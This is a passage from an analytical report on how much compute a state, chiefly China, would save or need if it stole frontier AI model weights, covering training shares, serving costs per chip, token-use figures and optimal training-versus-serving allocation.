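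Dean's own examples also add up to well under 40 per cent. One is a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months, and the other is reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Together they use 650,000 chip-months. Dean puts OpenAI's average use that year at 250,000 H100s, or 3 million chip-months in total, so the two examples account for about 22 per cent of the total.

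The experiments row is the weakest. Dean assumed that OpenAI used an average of 10,000 H100s for experiments, reasoning that this would allow a good range of large and small tests. He calls the table a best guess and "not an informed forecast". Epoch AI started from reported spending and found that the final runs could account for only a tenth of it. Epoch AI's estimate deserves more weight, although it can't separate rehearsals from synthetic data or basic research.

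Newer figures from Anthropic are relevant to the row for running AI researchers. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to follow how labs allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that R&D done by AI took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026. If R&D gets two-thirds of the company's compute, that is 8 per cent of the total, twice the 4 per cent that Dean forecast for 2026. Anthropic may be counting the compute for experiments that AI systems run as well as the compute for running the systems themselves, which would explain some of the difference.

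In the last column of Dean's table, training runs fall to a fifth of all compute, because Dean expects experiments to become the bottleneck as AI systems come up with more ideas to test. Dean's figure would then be much closer to Epoch AI's, and a state that stole a model and cancelled its own training run would free a smaller share of its chips than it would now.

### What share of the chips could a theft free?

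If a state uses half of its chips for development, and final training runs take a fifth of that half, then final runs use a tenth of the state's chip-time for the year. For a state with 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to using 10,000 chips all year or 30,000 for about four months. A theft that made all of that year's final runs unnecessary would free that tenth. One stolen model would usually free less, since developers also train other kinds of models and some of the year's runs may have finished before the theft.

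The sourced shares give the following results.

| Basis | Development as a share of compute | Final runs as a share of development | Final runs as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 9.6% | 7% |
| OpenAI, 2025, with the 2024 share for final runs | 50% | 9.6% | 5% |
| China, with Z.ai's share for final runs | 23% | 12.3% | 3% |
| China, with MiniMax's share for final runs | 23% | 22.6% | 5% |
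| Dean's leading company, 2024 (all training runs) | 65% | 62% | 40% |

The rows for China use Corvino's estimate that 77 per cent of the country's working chips are used to serve models. A country's development share should be lower than a leading AI lab's, because many of the country's chips belong to companies that only use AI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half.

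China's final training runs use relatively few chips. Corvino estimated that all Chinese model development needed about 128,000 H100-equivalents. If final runs take 12 to 23 per cent of that, they use 16,000 to 29,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that many every one to two weeks in 2026, though companies rarely trust its chips with large pre-training runs.

Even if Beijing had planned a much larger national run, using 300,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, it would have taken under 5 per cent of a year's chip-time on the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. It would have taken about 12 per cent of a year's chip-time on the 670,000 that are better suited to training. The second figure is more useful for a state that wants to train something else, because it would need those chips.

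These estimates assume that the experiments continue, but a state that cancels a model would presumably also cancel the trial runs for it, and perhaps the synthetic data it was preparing. Nobody has published figures that separate this work from general research. If half of the remaining development compute went into preparing the cancelled models, China's saving would rise from 3–5 per cent of working chips to about 13 or 14 per cent. A state that gave up development would free the full 23 per cent, but it would depend on stealing the next model too.

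### What would the state have trained instead?

So far, the saving has meant the compute that the state would have used on its own cancelled training run, because a state can only save chips that it would otherwise have used. The American developer usually used far more compute to train the stolen model, but that doesn't add to the state's saving.

Training a stolen model can take far more compute than the theft frees up, as GPT-4.5 and MiniMax illustrate. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 70,000 H100s for four months, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range, the run took about 8.5 million chip-days. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's entire R&D budget for a year would have bought about 2.9 million chip-days, and its final runs used about 0.7 million. If MiniMax had stolen GPT-4.5 and cancelled all its own final runs, it would have freed 0.7 million chip-days and gained a model that it could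 not have trained in a year even by giving up all its experiments. The other 7.8 million chip-days that went into GPT-4.5 would have given MiniMax a more capable model but no extra chips.

Companies short of compute are usually in this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. China as a whole is less constrained than its start-ups, since the chips inside its borders roughly match OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If Beijing could pool enough of them, it could plan a training run on the scale of the leaders' and would have more training to cancel if it stole a model.

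Even a follower that could reach the same level would probably use less compute than the leader did. OpenAI's o1 was the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, and several other developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. If the o1 estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek trained a comparable model with a tenth of the compute, without stealing any weights. Assuming that a stolen o1 would have saved DeepSeek all the compute OpenAI used to train it would therefore have overstated the saving about tenfold.

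The state can also download the best open-weight model, so theft can save only the training needed to bring that model up to the level of the stolen one. Open models are usually not far behind the leading ones. Epoch AI expects the leading models' capabilities to be widely available in open models in less than a year, and the lag has stayed roughly constant.

Suppose a state plans one large training run in spring and another in autumn, and in February it steals a model better than anything the spring run could produce. It can cancel the spring run. But open-weight models may nearly catch up with the stolen one by autumn, in which case the state would still need its second run as much as before. The theft would then have saved one run and moved the state forward by some months. If a Chinese company had been about to release an equally good model for free, the state could have cancelled the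 spring run anyway, and the theft would have saved no training compute.

Stealing an unreleased model might save more compute. American companies can keep their strongest models to themselves, which also prevents anyone from copying them by distillation. A state that stole one might stay ahead of the open models for longer and be able to skip more than one training run. But it would save only the compute it had planned to use on those runs, and it might never have planned a run as large as the one that produced the stolen model.

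### What the next model still needs

If the state wants to develop a successor to the stolen model, it will still need most of its development chips for that work. MiniMax and Z.ai had access to published research, and MiniMax apparently also had a great many of Claude's answers. Both companies still spent several times as much on other R&D as on final training runs. Epoch AI concludes that copying other people's innovations has not eliminated the cost of experiments.

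The compute needed to develop new training methods is also rising. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each, Barnett estimated how much compute its inventors needed and how fast their hardware was. Among the innovations that took significant resources, these requirements doubled every year. A state that kept its compute for experiments constant could therefore test fewer of the ideas that need a lot of compute each year. Its researchers would want any chips freed by a cancelled training run, and might use them all for experiments rather than for a larger final run.

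The stolen weights would reveal the model's architecture, so engineers wouldn't have to test dozens of alternatives to find one that works at that scale. The state could also distil the stolen model, using it as a teacher for models of its own. The evidence on how much compute this saves is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer come close to the leading models' broad abilities with several times less compute.

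A developer can get much of that saving without stealing weights, though. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. A stolen model would add a teacher that nobody could cut off, but the thief would have to run it on its own chips. Distillation also mainly helps a developer catch up. To get good at long reasoning, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, and a developer that wants to overtake the teacher has to find improvements that the teacher doesn't have.

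A thief could save more by building on the stolen model itself. Dean expects leading companies to do no large pre-training runs in 2027 and to use 90 to 95 per cent of their training compute to post-train a large model from the year before. A thief could do the same with stolen weights, skipping pre-training for as long as the stolen model remained good enough to build on. That would save the scarcest chips, since pre-training is the job Chinese-made chips do worst. But if Dean is right, post-training would by then use most of the training compute, and the thief would have to supply that itself.

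### What are stolen weights worth?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered what would happen if developers stopped enlarging their training runs and instead had models compute for longer on each request. Training would stay at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the compute for using a model grew a hundredfold. Stolen weights would then be worth the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that Ord noted was falling about fourfold a year thanks to better algorithms and cheaper computing. At that rate, a run that costs $400 million today would cost $100 million in a year and $25 million in two. Running the model at the scale on which people use the leading models would still cost the thief far more than the training it had avoided.

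Ord was more cautious by October. In the technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) moved the plateau up to the level of GPT-5 and said that the shift would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. Ord also dropped the sentence about the fourfold fall, so the argument now rests on the running costs that a thief can't escape. The report adds an exception for thieves who want excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as learning how to make a chemical or biological weapon. These thieves could use a lot of computing for each task, so extra computing when running the models would bring more of them up to the level needed.

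The February argument is right about any particular model. A state could probably train an equivalent of whatever it steals this year with much less compute in two years' time, so the theft saves less training compute the longer the state waits to use the model. But this decline is for a fixed level of ability, and the leading developers keep making more capable models. If their training runs keep growing, the newest model can take more compute to replace each year, even as last year's takes less. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which fits Ord's plateau, but Epoch AI treated it as an exception. OpenAI had previously scaled up training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation, and Epoch AI thought that growth could return strongly once the company had more chips.

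Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, had put a much higher value on weights in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (August 2024). Nevo described weights as the product of compute, training data and methods that took years to develop, all of them expensive. Estimates put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A thief would avoid spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more counting talent and infrastructure. Running a model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which Nevo called negligible. Theft might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

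Nevo and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because they have different thieves in mind. Nevo worried mainly about someone using a model to do something terrible, which needn't take many tokens. Ord's thief wants to use the model about as widely as its developer does. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the $200 million for Gemini Ultra would buy 40 trillion tokens. That would last an intelligence service a very long time, but it would last only three weeks at the rate Dean estimates for OpenAI in 2024, about 2 trillion tokens a day.

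A good part of what Nevo counts would also free no chips. A state that steals a leading model saves the money and time needed to collect terabytes of text and hire people who know how to train such a model, and that may be the best reason to steal one. But the theft frees only the chips that the state's own cancelled training run would have used.

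## How much compute would it take to run a stolen model?

China's final training runs use perhaps 16,000 to 29,000 H100-equivalents over a year, so a theft that made all those runs unnecessary would free about that many. How much this matters depends on how many copies of the stolen model those chips could run. A few multiplications give a rough estimate, and measurements of real systems show how far off it might be.

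### The price of an agent in training compute

Most large models now consist of many experts and use only some of their weights, called active weights or active parameters, for any one token. For each token, a chip does about two operations per active weight, one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also includes the computation needed to relate each new token to everything earlier in the conversation, which is small in a short exchange and large in a long one.

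Suppose the stolen model has 200 billion active weights. This number is invented, because the leading American developers don't publish theirs. Generating each token then takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but Dean assumes it achieves only 10 per cent of this when serving a model. At that rate, one chip produces 250 tokens a second, and a million chips produce 250 million.

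An agent that writes 100 tokens a second would use two-fifths of a chip, so a million H100-equivalents could run 2.5 million agents. That speed is realistic, since Chinese models averaged 78 tokens a second in August 2026 and typical foreign ones 113, according to *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿* (2026), a summary by the financial site 金融界 of a report by CAICT, a Chinese government research academy.

Chips run closer to their rated speed in training than in serving. The same million chips would do about 3 × 10²⁷ operations if they trained a model at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. Moving 100,000 chips from training to serving for a quarter would therefore let the state run 250,000 more agents but reduce its training by 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At the 15 to 35 per cent utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training, the reduction would be between 1.2 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

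With 3 × 10²⁶ operations, DeepSeek could have trained R1 more than 70 times. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If the 16,000 to 29,000 chips from China's final training runs were used to run the stolen model instead, they would run only about 40,000 to 72,000 agents.

This exchange rate applies only to chips that can do both jobs. Agents that run on H20s cost the state hardly any pre-training.

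### Why serving uses so little of a chip's speed

The 10 per cent in the example comes mainly from the limit on memory bandwidth. *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (2026) describes how this limit leaves much of a chip's arithmetic hardware idle during decoding. If each weight takes up one byte, the chips must reread the example model's 200 gigabytes of active weights for every token. An H100 can read about 3.6 terabytes a second, so when serving a single user it would contribute 18 tokens a second and use less than 1 per cent of its arithmetic speed.

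Operators get round this by generating text for many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model that has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. When each user had supplied about 8,000 tokens of text, the rack's total output kept rising until it had some 870 users. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic speed was the limit, and extra users only slowed everyone down. With 25,000 tokens of text each, the rack reached that point at 130 users.

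The stored record of a long conversation takes up memory too. Agents need especially large amounts because they keep the files they have opened and the results of every step. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, then estimated how much output all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce running Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 8 million H100-equivalents. The last column below converts Epoch AI's estimates to the stolen model, assuming that output is inversely proportional to the number of active weights.

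| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Kimi K2.6 on all Blackwell chips, tokens written per second | Stolen model on a million H100-equivalents, tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

The example's 250 million falls between the top two rows, so it is reasonable for chat and light agent work. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic because Epoch AI treated every request as new. An agent's next request mostly repeats the last one, so the chips can reuse the stored record of the repeated text instead of processing it again. SemiAnalysis points out that this saves arithmetic but puts more strain on memory, and operators may have to move part of the record to slower storage.

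The number of agents a chip can run depends heavily on the type of chip. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can support at an acceptable speed by replaying real coding sessions. Nvidia reports that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, its recent GB300 supported 57.5 agents per chip and its older H200 only 1.4. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so it supported 23 agents per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.5 in the example. But China has hardly any GB300s. V4 Pro almost certainly has fewer active weights than the example's model, so the example overstates how many agents H200s could run, and 100,000 H200s might run well under 140,000 agents.

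### Larger models and longer reasoning

Doubling a model's active weights halves the number of agents the same chips can run. This table shows what 100,000 H100-equivalents could do at 10 per cent utilisation.

| Active weights | Agents at 100 tokens a second | Tasks a day at 10,000 tokens each | Tasks a day at 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.5 million | 2.2 billion | 220 million |
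| 50 billion | 1 million | 860 million | 86 million |
| 200 billion | 250,000 | 220 million | 22 million |
| 2 trillion | 25,000 | 22 million | 2.2 million |

Dean forecasts that in early 2027 a leading company will run 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion active weights, at 230 tokens a second each, on 400,000 H100-equivalents. By the method used here, those chips would run only about 20,000 agents at 100 tokens a second. Dean considered only memory limits and assumed chips built for serving models, with twice as much memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic speed as an H100. But running that many copies would require more than three times the chips' rated 16-bit arithmetic speed. It might just be possible with 4-bit numbers, which recent chips process about four times as fast, if the chips ran near their limit all the time. A state with older chips shouldn't expect to run nearly as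 many copies at that speed.

The last two columns of the table differ only in how much the model writes for each task. A model that reasons at length writes out many steps before it answers, and all of them take compute to generate. Dean assumes about eight tokens of reasoning for each token of the answer.

A developer can make a model better at hard problems by training it more or by letting it reason for longer. Extra training takes a fixed amount of compute, whereas longer reasoning takes extra compute on every task. Suppose a model could match a better-trained one by writing 100,000 tokens per task instead of 10,000. In the example, the extra 90,000 tokens take one chip six minutes. If the extra training would have taken 100,000 chips for 90 days, longer reasoning uses less compute until the model has done about 2.2 billion tasks. An intelligence service with a million tasks a year would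 take more than 2,000 years to reach that number. *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026) reports that China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June. If each of them gave the model one task a day, they would reach it in just over three days.

A thief doesn't have to train a stolen model but still needs chips to run its reasoning. The more the model relies on long reasoning, the more of its ability depends on compute the thief must supply, which is why Ord expected the shift to reasoning to reduce the value of securing weights.

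Long reasoning also lengthens the text the model has to keep track of, and some designs handle this better than others. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the wait for the first token grew with the square of the text's length in two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to length in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Waiting time is only a rough guide to compute use, but two stolen models of similar ability could evidently need very different amounts of compute for long tasks.

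### Running a model built for other chips

A stolen American model would probably cost China more per token to run than a Chinese one, partly because it would be larger. Moonshot charges $4 per million tokens written by Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run per token, and Epoch AI infers that it is a significantly larger model. Prices are indirect evidence of running costs. A better model may also need fewer tokens to finish a task, though the technology analyst Evans notes in *Ways to think about token pricing* that new models can need far more or far fewer tokens for the same task.

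American developers also design their models for chips that China mostly doesn't have. The chips in a GB300 rack share about 20 terabytes of fast memory, while the eight chips in an H200 server share 1.1 terabytes. At half a byte per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights fill 0.8 terabytes, which leaves an H200 server little room for users' conversations. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, needs 1.4 terabytes, so the operator has to split it across servers connected by slower links. Nvidia reports that for the same electric power, GB300s produce up to 15 times as much output as H200s with V4 Pro and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. Nvidia sells the newer system and chose the comparison, but the H200's disadvantage with very large models follows from its smaller memory.

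Huawei's 384-chip system, CloudMatrix384, avoids this particular problem, because even a very large model fits in its combined memory.

Measurements suggest that the 910C can also serve models well. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek model running on 144 of the chips produced 2,400 tokens a second per chip, or about 345,000 in total. DeepSeek's R1 has 37 billion active weights. If output is inversely proportional to active weights, each 910C would produce about 440 tokens a second with the example's model. That is nearly 600 per H100-equivalent, more than twice the example's figure.

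The test was also a best case. The engineers measured the maximum rate at which their own software could write text, and each user got only 20 tokens a second, so an agent would take five times as long over its work as in the example. Even with Huawei's fast links, sending data between experts on different chips took 36 per cent of the time per token. And because DeepSeek's model was open, the engineers could take their time tuning their software to it. The test does show that Huawei's hardware would not prevent a state from serving a large model on a national scale.

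The software is a bigger obstacle for a newly stolen model. Ascend chips need a separate version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend systems, reports that this version replaces large parts of the original and, depending on the release, supports only some of the features that vLLM has on Nvidia chips. An American developer's private model might need operations that nobody has written for Ascend. Engineers can write them, but the chips will do less work until they are written well. If utilisation fell from 10 to 5 per cent, 100,000 H100-equivalents would run 125,000 agents instead of 250,000.

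The thief may lack speculative decoding, an efficient serving method in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. A state that stole only the large model would have to train the small one itself, which takes little compute but some time.

### What the state wants the model for

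The number of chips needed depends most on who uses the model and how much they use it. The estimates below are for the model in the example, which has 200 billion active weights.

| Use | Assumption | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist team | 1,000 people, 800,000 tokens a day each | about 40 |
| Hacking campaign | 10,000 agents working around the clock | 4,000 |
| Software engineers in favoured companies | 1 million people, 1 million tokens written a day each | 50,000–100,000 |
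| Public chatbot | 700 million people, ten answers of 1,000 tokens a day each | 320,000 |
| All of China's AI token use in June 2026 | 175 trillion or 500 trillion tokens a day, read and written | 600,000 or 1.6–1.9 million |

A small team needs so few chips that the shortage hardly affects it. It needs at least enough to hold one copy of the model in memory. If the stolen model had the same proportion of active weights as Kimi K2.6, it would have about 6 trillion weights in total, and one copy would fill roughly 35 H100s, not counting the memory needed for conversations. Dean allowed 1,000 H100s for OpenAI's staff of about 1,000 in 2024, but for a model with ten times as many active weights. Even 1,000 H100s is less than 0.1% of the chips in China, so a state that only wants to study the model, or use it for a few important operations, can do so without delaying any training.

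The figure for engineers comes from Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI assumes the models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, so they wrote about a million tokens per employee per day. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for 5 million written tokens at the price of Claude Opus 4.7. If a million Chinese engineers used the stolen model that heavily, they would need 250,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents.

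The chatbot estimate is an average over the whole day. If the chips were busy only 55 per cent of the time, as Corvino assumed for China's serving chips, the service would need about 590,000 chips, or a third of those in the country at the end of 2025. This figure is for short answers without long reasoning. The state could use some of the idle hours at night to run agents without deadlines.

### China's token use

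Official figures for China's daily token use differ widely. *Libro azul de Wuzhen*, an account of a blue book that China's cyberspace academy presented in November, gives 140 trillion for March. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, counted more than 175 trillion for June. *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), from 人民日报, the Communist Party's main newspaper, gives more than 500 trillion for the same month, as does TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). CAICT's figure is also about 500 trillion, nearly four times its December figure.

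The bodies probably count different services. If they all measured the same thing, daily use would have barely grown between December and March and then more than tripled by June. The larger figure is also hard to reconcile with a global estimate. It comes to 5.8 billion tokens a second, while Exponential View, a research newsletter that Epoch AI cites, estimated use across all the world's providers at about 5 billion a second earlier in the year.

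The bottom row of the table assumes that models read between 8 and 25 tokens for each one they write, and uses the matching speeds for Blackwell chips. If the 500 trillion figure is right, moving all this work to the stolen model would take about as many chips as China had within its borders at the end of 2025, and more if the chips were older. If the 175 trillion figure is right, it would take about a third as many. Smaller models do most of this work now, and there would be little point in using the stolen one for all of it. But the state would have to decide who gets access, and the companies it refused would have reason to keep asking.

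### Demand is growing faster than supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers processed. Epoch AI calls the comparison highly uncertain, partly because nobody knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and some of the growth may have come from small models that need few chips.

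Rising prices and rationing suggest that compute is in short supply. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened its customers' limits at peak hours and that OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant surged. In China, CAICT found that the average price of using a model had nearly doubled since the second half of 2025, after two years of price cuts.

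Evans thinks the compute shortage is temporary. He attributes it to AI's sudden success in one use, software development, and expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centres and steady efficiency gains to relieve it. He may well be right about the United States. But a state under export controls can't buy most of the chips that will go into those data centres, and it would be stealing the model partly for its ability to write software.

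The controls also keep China from much of the recent improvement in serving models. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 finding listed in *AI scaling*. Newer chips are much better at running agents than you would expect from their arithmetic speed, as the GB300's results show. China's capacity has probably grown more in line with its computing power, unless Huawei's newer systems have made similar gains.

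China's computing power is still growing quickly. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives an official total of 2,185 quintillion operations a second at the end of June, up 177 per cent in a year. The official figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 quintillion. If both refer to 16-bit arithmetic, China added about 100,000 H100-equivalents a month in the first half of 2026, which roughly matches the estimates for Huawei's output and smuggling. At that pace, one month's growth would supply the chips for the example's 250,000 agents. The state could run the agents without taking chips from a training run already under way, but its next run would start with 100,000 fewer chips than it might have had.

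## What division makes the best use of a fixed number of chips?

A state deciding whether to give 100,000 chips to agents or to its next training run should compare what one more chip would add in each use. It should keep moving chips to whichever use would gain more from an extra chip, and the best division is reached when the gain is the same in both. Theft changes what a chip can add in each use, so it also changes the best division.

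### The rule for a developer that trains its own models

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil worked out the best division for an ordinary developer. A developer can train a small model for so long that it matches a larger one and takes less compute to run, or it can use less compute on training and have the model try each problem many times. Many combinations of training and serving compute give users the same quality, and the developer wants the one that uses the least compute in total.

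Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) to train a model and 100 to serve it. If ten times the training compute let it serve equally good answers with a tenth of the serving compute, it could use 10 zettaFLOP for each, cutting the total from 101 to 20.

Suppose a developer who cuts training compute by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) has to raise serving compute by α orders of magnitude to keep the quality the same. If training uses T and serving uses I, then T × 10^(−βt) and I × 10^(αt) give the same quality for any value of t. At the combination that uses the least total compute, a tiny change in t leaves the total unchanged, so the compute saved on training, proportional to βT, must equal the compute added to serving, proportional to αI. Setting βT = αI gives training a share of α/(α + β) and serving a share of β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, the developer should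 split its compute evenly.

In Erdil's main example, a developer has 300 zettaFLOP, and two orders of magnitude of serving compute replace one of training (α = 2, β = 1). From an even split, 150 each, the developer could raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to 189, and cut serving by 0.2, to 95. Users would get the same quality for a total of about 283. The rule gives 200 for training and 100 for serving, and from there the same step would raise the total to 315. The even split wastes only about 6 per cent of the compute, so a developer can do quite well without knowing α and β precisely.

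The values of α and β come from *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023), which surveys several techniques. The last column below applies Erdil's rule to three of them.

| Technique | Training compute, orders of magnitude (β) | Serving compute, orders of magnitude (α) | Best training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning (removing weights that matter little) | 0.7 | 1 | 59% |
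| Trying repeatedly and filtering the results | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, assumes that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude more serving compute, which puts the best training share between 50 and 67 per cent. It also limits this trade, because most techniques for making it can shift compute by only one or two orders of magnitude. A hard enough task needs a better-trained model, however long the existing one works on it.

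OpenAI's roughly even division in 2025 fits the rule if all R&D counts as training. If only final training runs count, it fits badly, because those runs used about a tenth as much compute as serving. Including experiments seems fairer, because developers use them to find ways to make models better or cheaper to run.

### Why a thief's best split is different

Erdil's developer uses compute for both training and serving, but a state that steals a model needs compute only for serving. Suppose α and β are equal, so that quality depends on T multiplied by I, and a state uses 100 zettaFLOP for each. It then steals a model that took 1,000 zettaFLOP to train. It can provide the same quality with 10 zettaFLOP of serving, which leaves 190 of its 200 zettaFLOP free.

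The state could use some of that compute to train the stolen model further. If this training simply adds to the developer's, the rule applies to the state's own compute, C, plus the compute that went into the stolen model, S. The best total for training is then α/(α + β) of C + S. The developer has already supplied S, so the state should add (αC − βS)/(α + β), or nothing if this is negative. When α and β are equal, the state should train only if C is greater than S, and should then use half the difference for training.

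By this reckoning, a thief with few chips should use them all to run the stolen model, while one with many should divide them almost as it would have without the theft. If MiniMax had stolen GPT-4.5, it should have used all of its 2.9 million chip-days a year to run it, since the model took perhaps 8.5 million to train. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China provide 657 million chip-days a year. If they all belonged to one planner, stealing GPT-4.5 would lower the best training share only from 50 to 49 per cent. Counting the experiments behind GPT-4.5 as ten times its final run would lower the share to 44 per cent.

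These figures depend on the thief being able to continue training smoothly from where the developer stopped, which is doubtful without the training code and data. They also leave out how much people use the model. Erdil's rule minimizes the compute needed for a given amount of work and, as Erdil notes, assumes developers can foresee demand. But a state that steals a better model will probably want more work from it.

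### Adding demand

The following illustrative calculation is unpublished and uses invented numbers. Suppose stealing a model multiplies the useful work each serving chip can do by m, after accounting for the stolen model's size. If the stolen model uses twice as much compute per token as the state's own model but finishes a task in a sixth of the tokens, m is 3.

The effect on serving depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the cost of a unit of useful work falls by 1 per cent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that total spending rises only if ε is greater than 1, because use then grows by a larger percentage than the cost falls.

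With m = 3, each unit of work needs a third as many chips. If ε is 2, people want nine times as much work, which takes three times as many chips. If ε is 0.5, they want 1.73 times as much work, which takes only 58 per cent as many chips. For a state that had been serving on half its chips, meeting that demand would take 150 per cent of its chips in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. It can't use 150 per cent, and as it moves chips out of training, the remaining training chips become more valuable, so at some point it should stop moving them.

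To find that point, let s be the share of chips used for serving. Those chips do work proportional to ms. People do the most valuable tasks first, so the value of one more unit of work falls as the total grows. With constant elasticity ε, that value is proportional to (ms)^(−1/ε). An extra chip does m units of work, so its value is proportional to m × (ms)^(−1/ε), which equals m^(1 − 1/ε) × s^(−1/ε). If s stays the same, theft therefore multiplies the value of a serving chip by m^(1 − 1/ε). For m = 3, this factor is 1.73 if ε is 2, and one-third if ε is 0.5. If ε is 1, the factor is 1, and the theft has no effect on the best division.

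On the training side, suppose that value grows with the square root of compute, so that four times the compute gives twice the value. An extra training chip is then worth an amount proportional to (1 − s)^(−1/2). If an even split was best before the theft, the new best split satisfies

3^(1 − 1/ε) × (2s)^(−1/ε) = (2(1 − s))^(−1/2).

For ε = 2, squaring both sides gives 3/(2s) = 1/(2(1 − s)), so s = 3(1 − s) and serving should take 75 per cent of the chips. For ε = 0.5, writing x for 2s and rearranging gives 9x⁴ = 2 − x. The solution is x ≈ 0.625, so serving should take about 31 per cent of them.

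At 75 per cent, the state gets 4.5 times as much work out of its serving chips as before, and even at 31 per cent it gets nearly twice as much.

The best division depends more on the starting point than on the assumption that the value of training grows with the square root of compute. If the value grew only with the logarithm of compute, the best serving shares would be 67 per cent for ε = 2 and 33 per cent for ε = 0.5. Corvino estimated that serving already takes 77 per cent of the chips in use in China. If that was the best division before the theft, the best serving share afterwards would be 91 per cent for ε = 2 and 53 per cent for ε = 0.5. China couldn't take full advantage of the 53 per cent division, because nearly two-thirds of its chips are poorly suited to large training runs.

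An m of 3 is fairly modest compared with recent progress. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. At those rates, prices fall to a third in two to six months. China's models are about half a year behind, so theft could plausibly bring a gain of this size. But prices fall partly because developers reach the same level with smaller models and better serving software. A thief who takes one large model gets only some of those improvements, and for simple tasks that a small model already does well, m could be below 1.

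### How elastic is demand for AI services?

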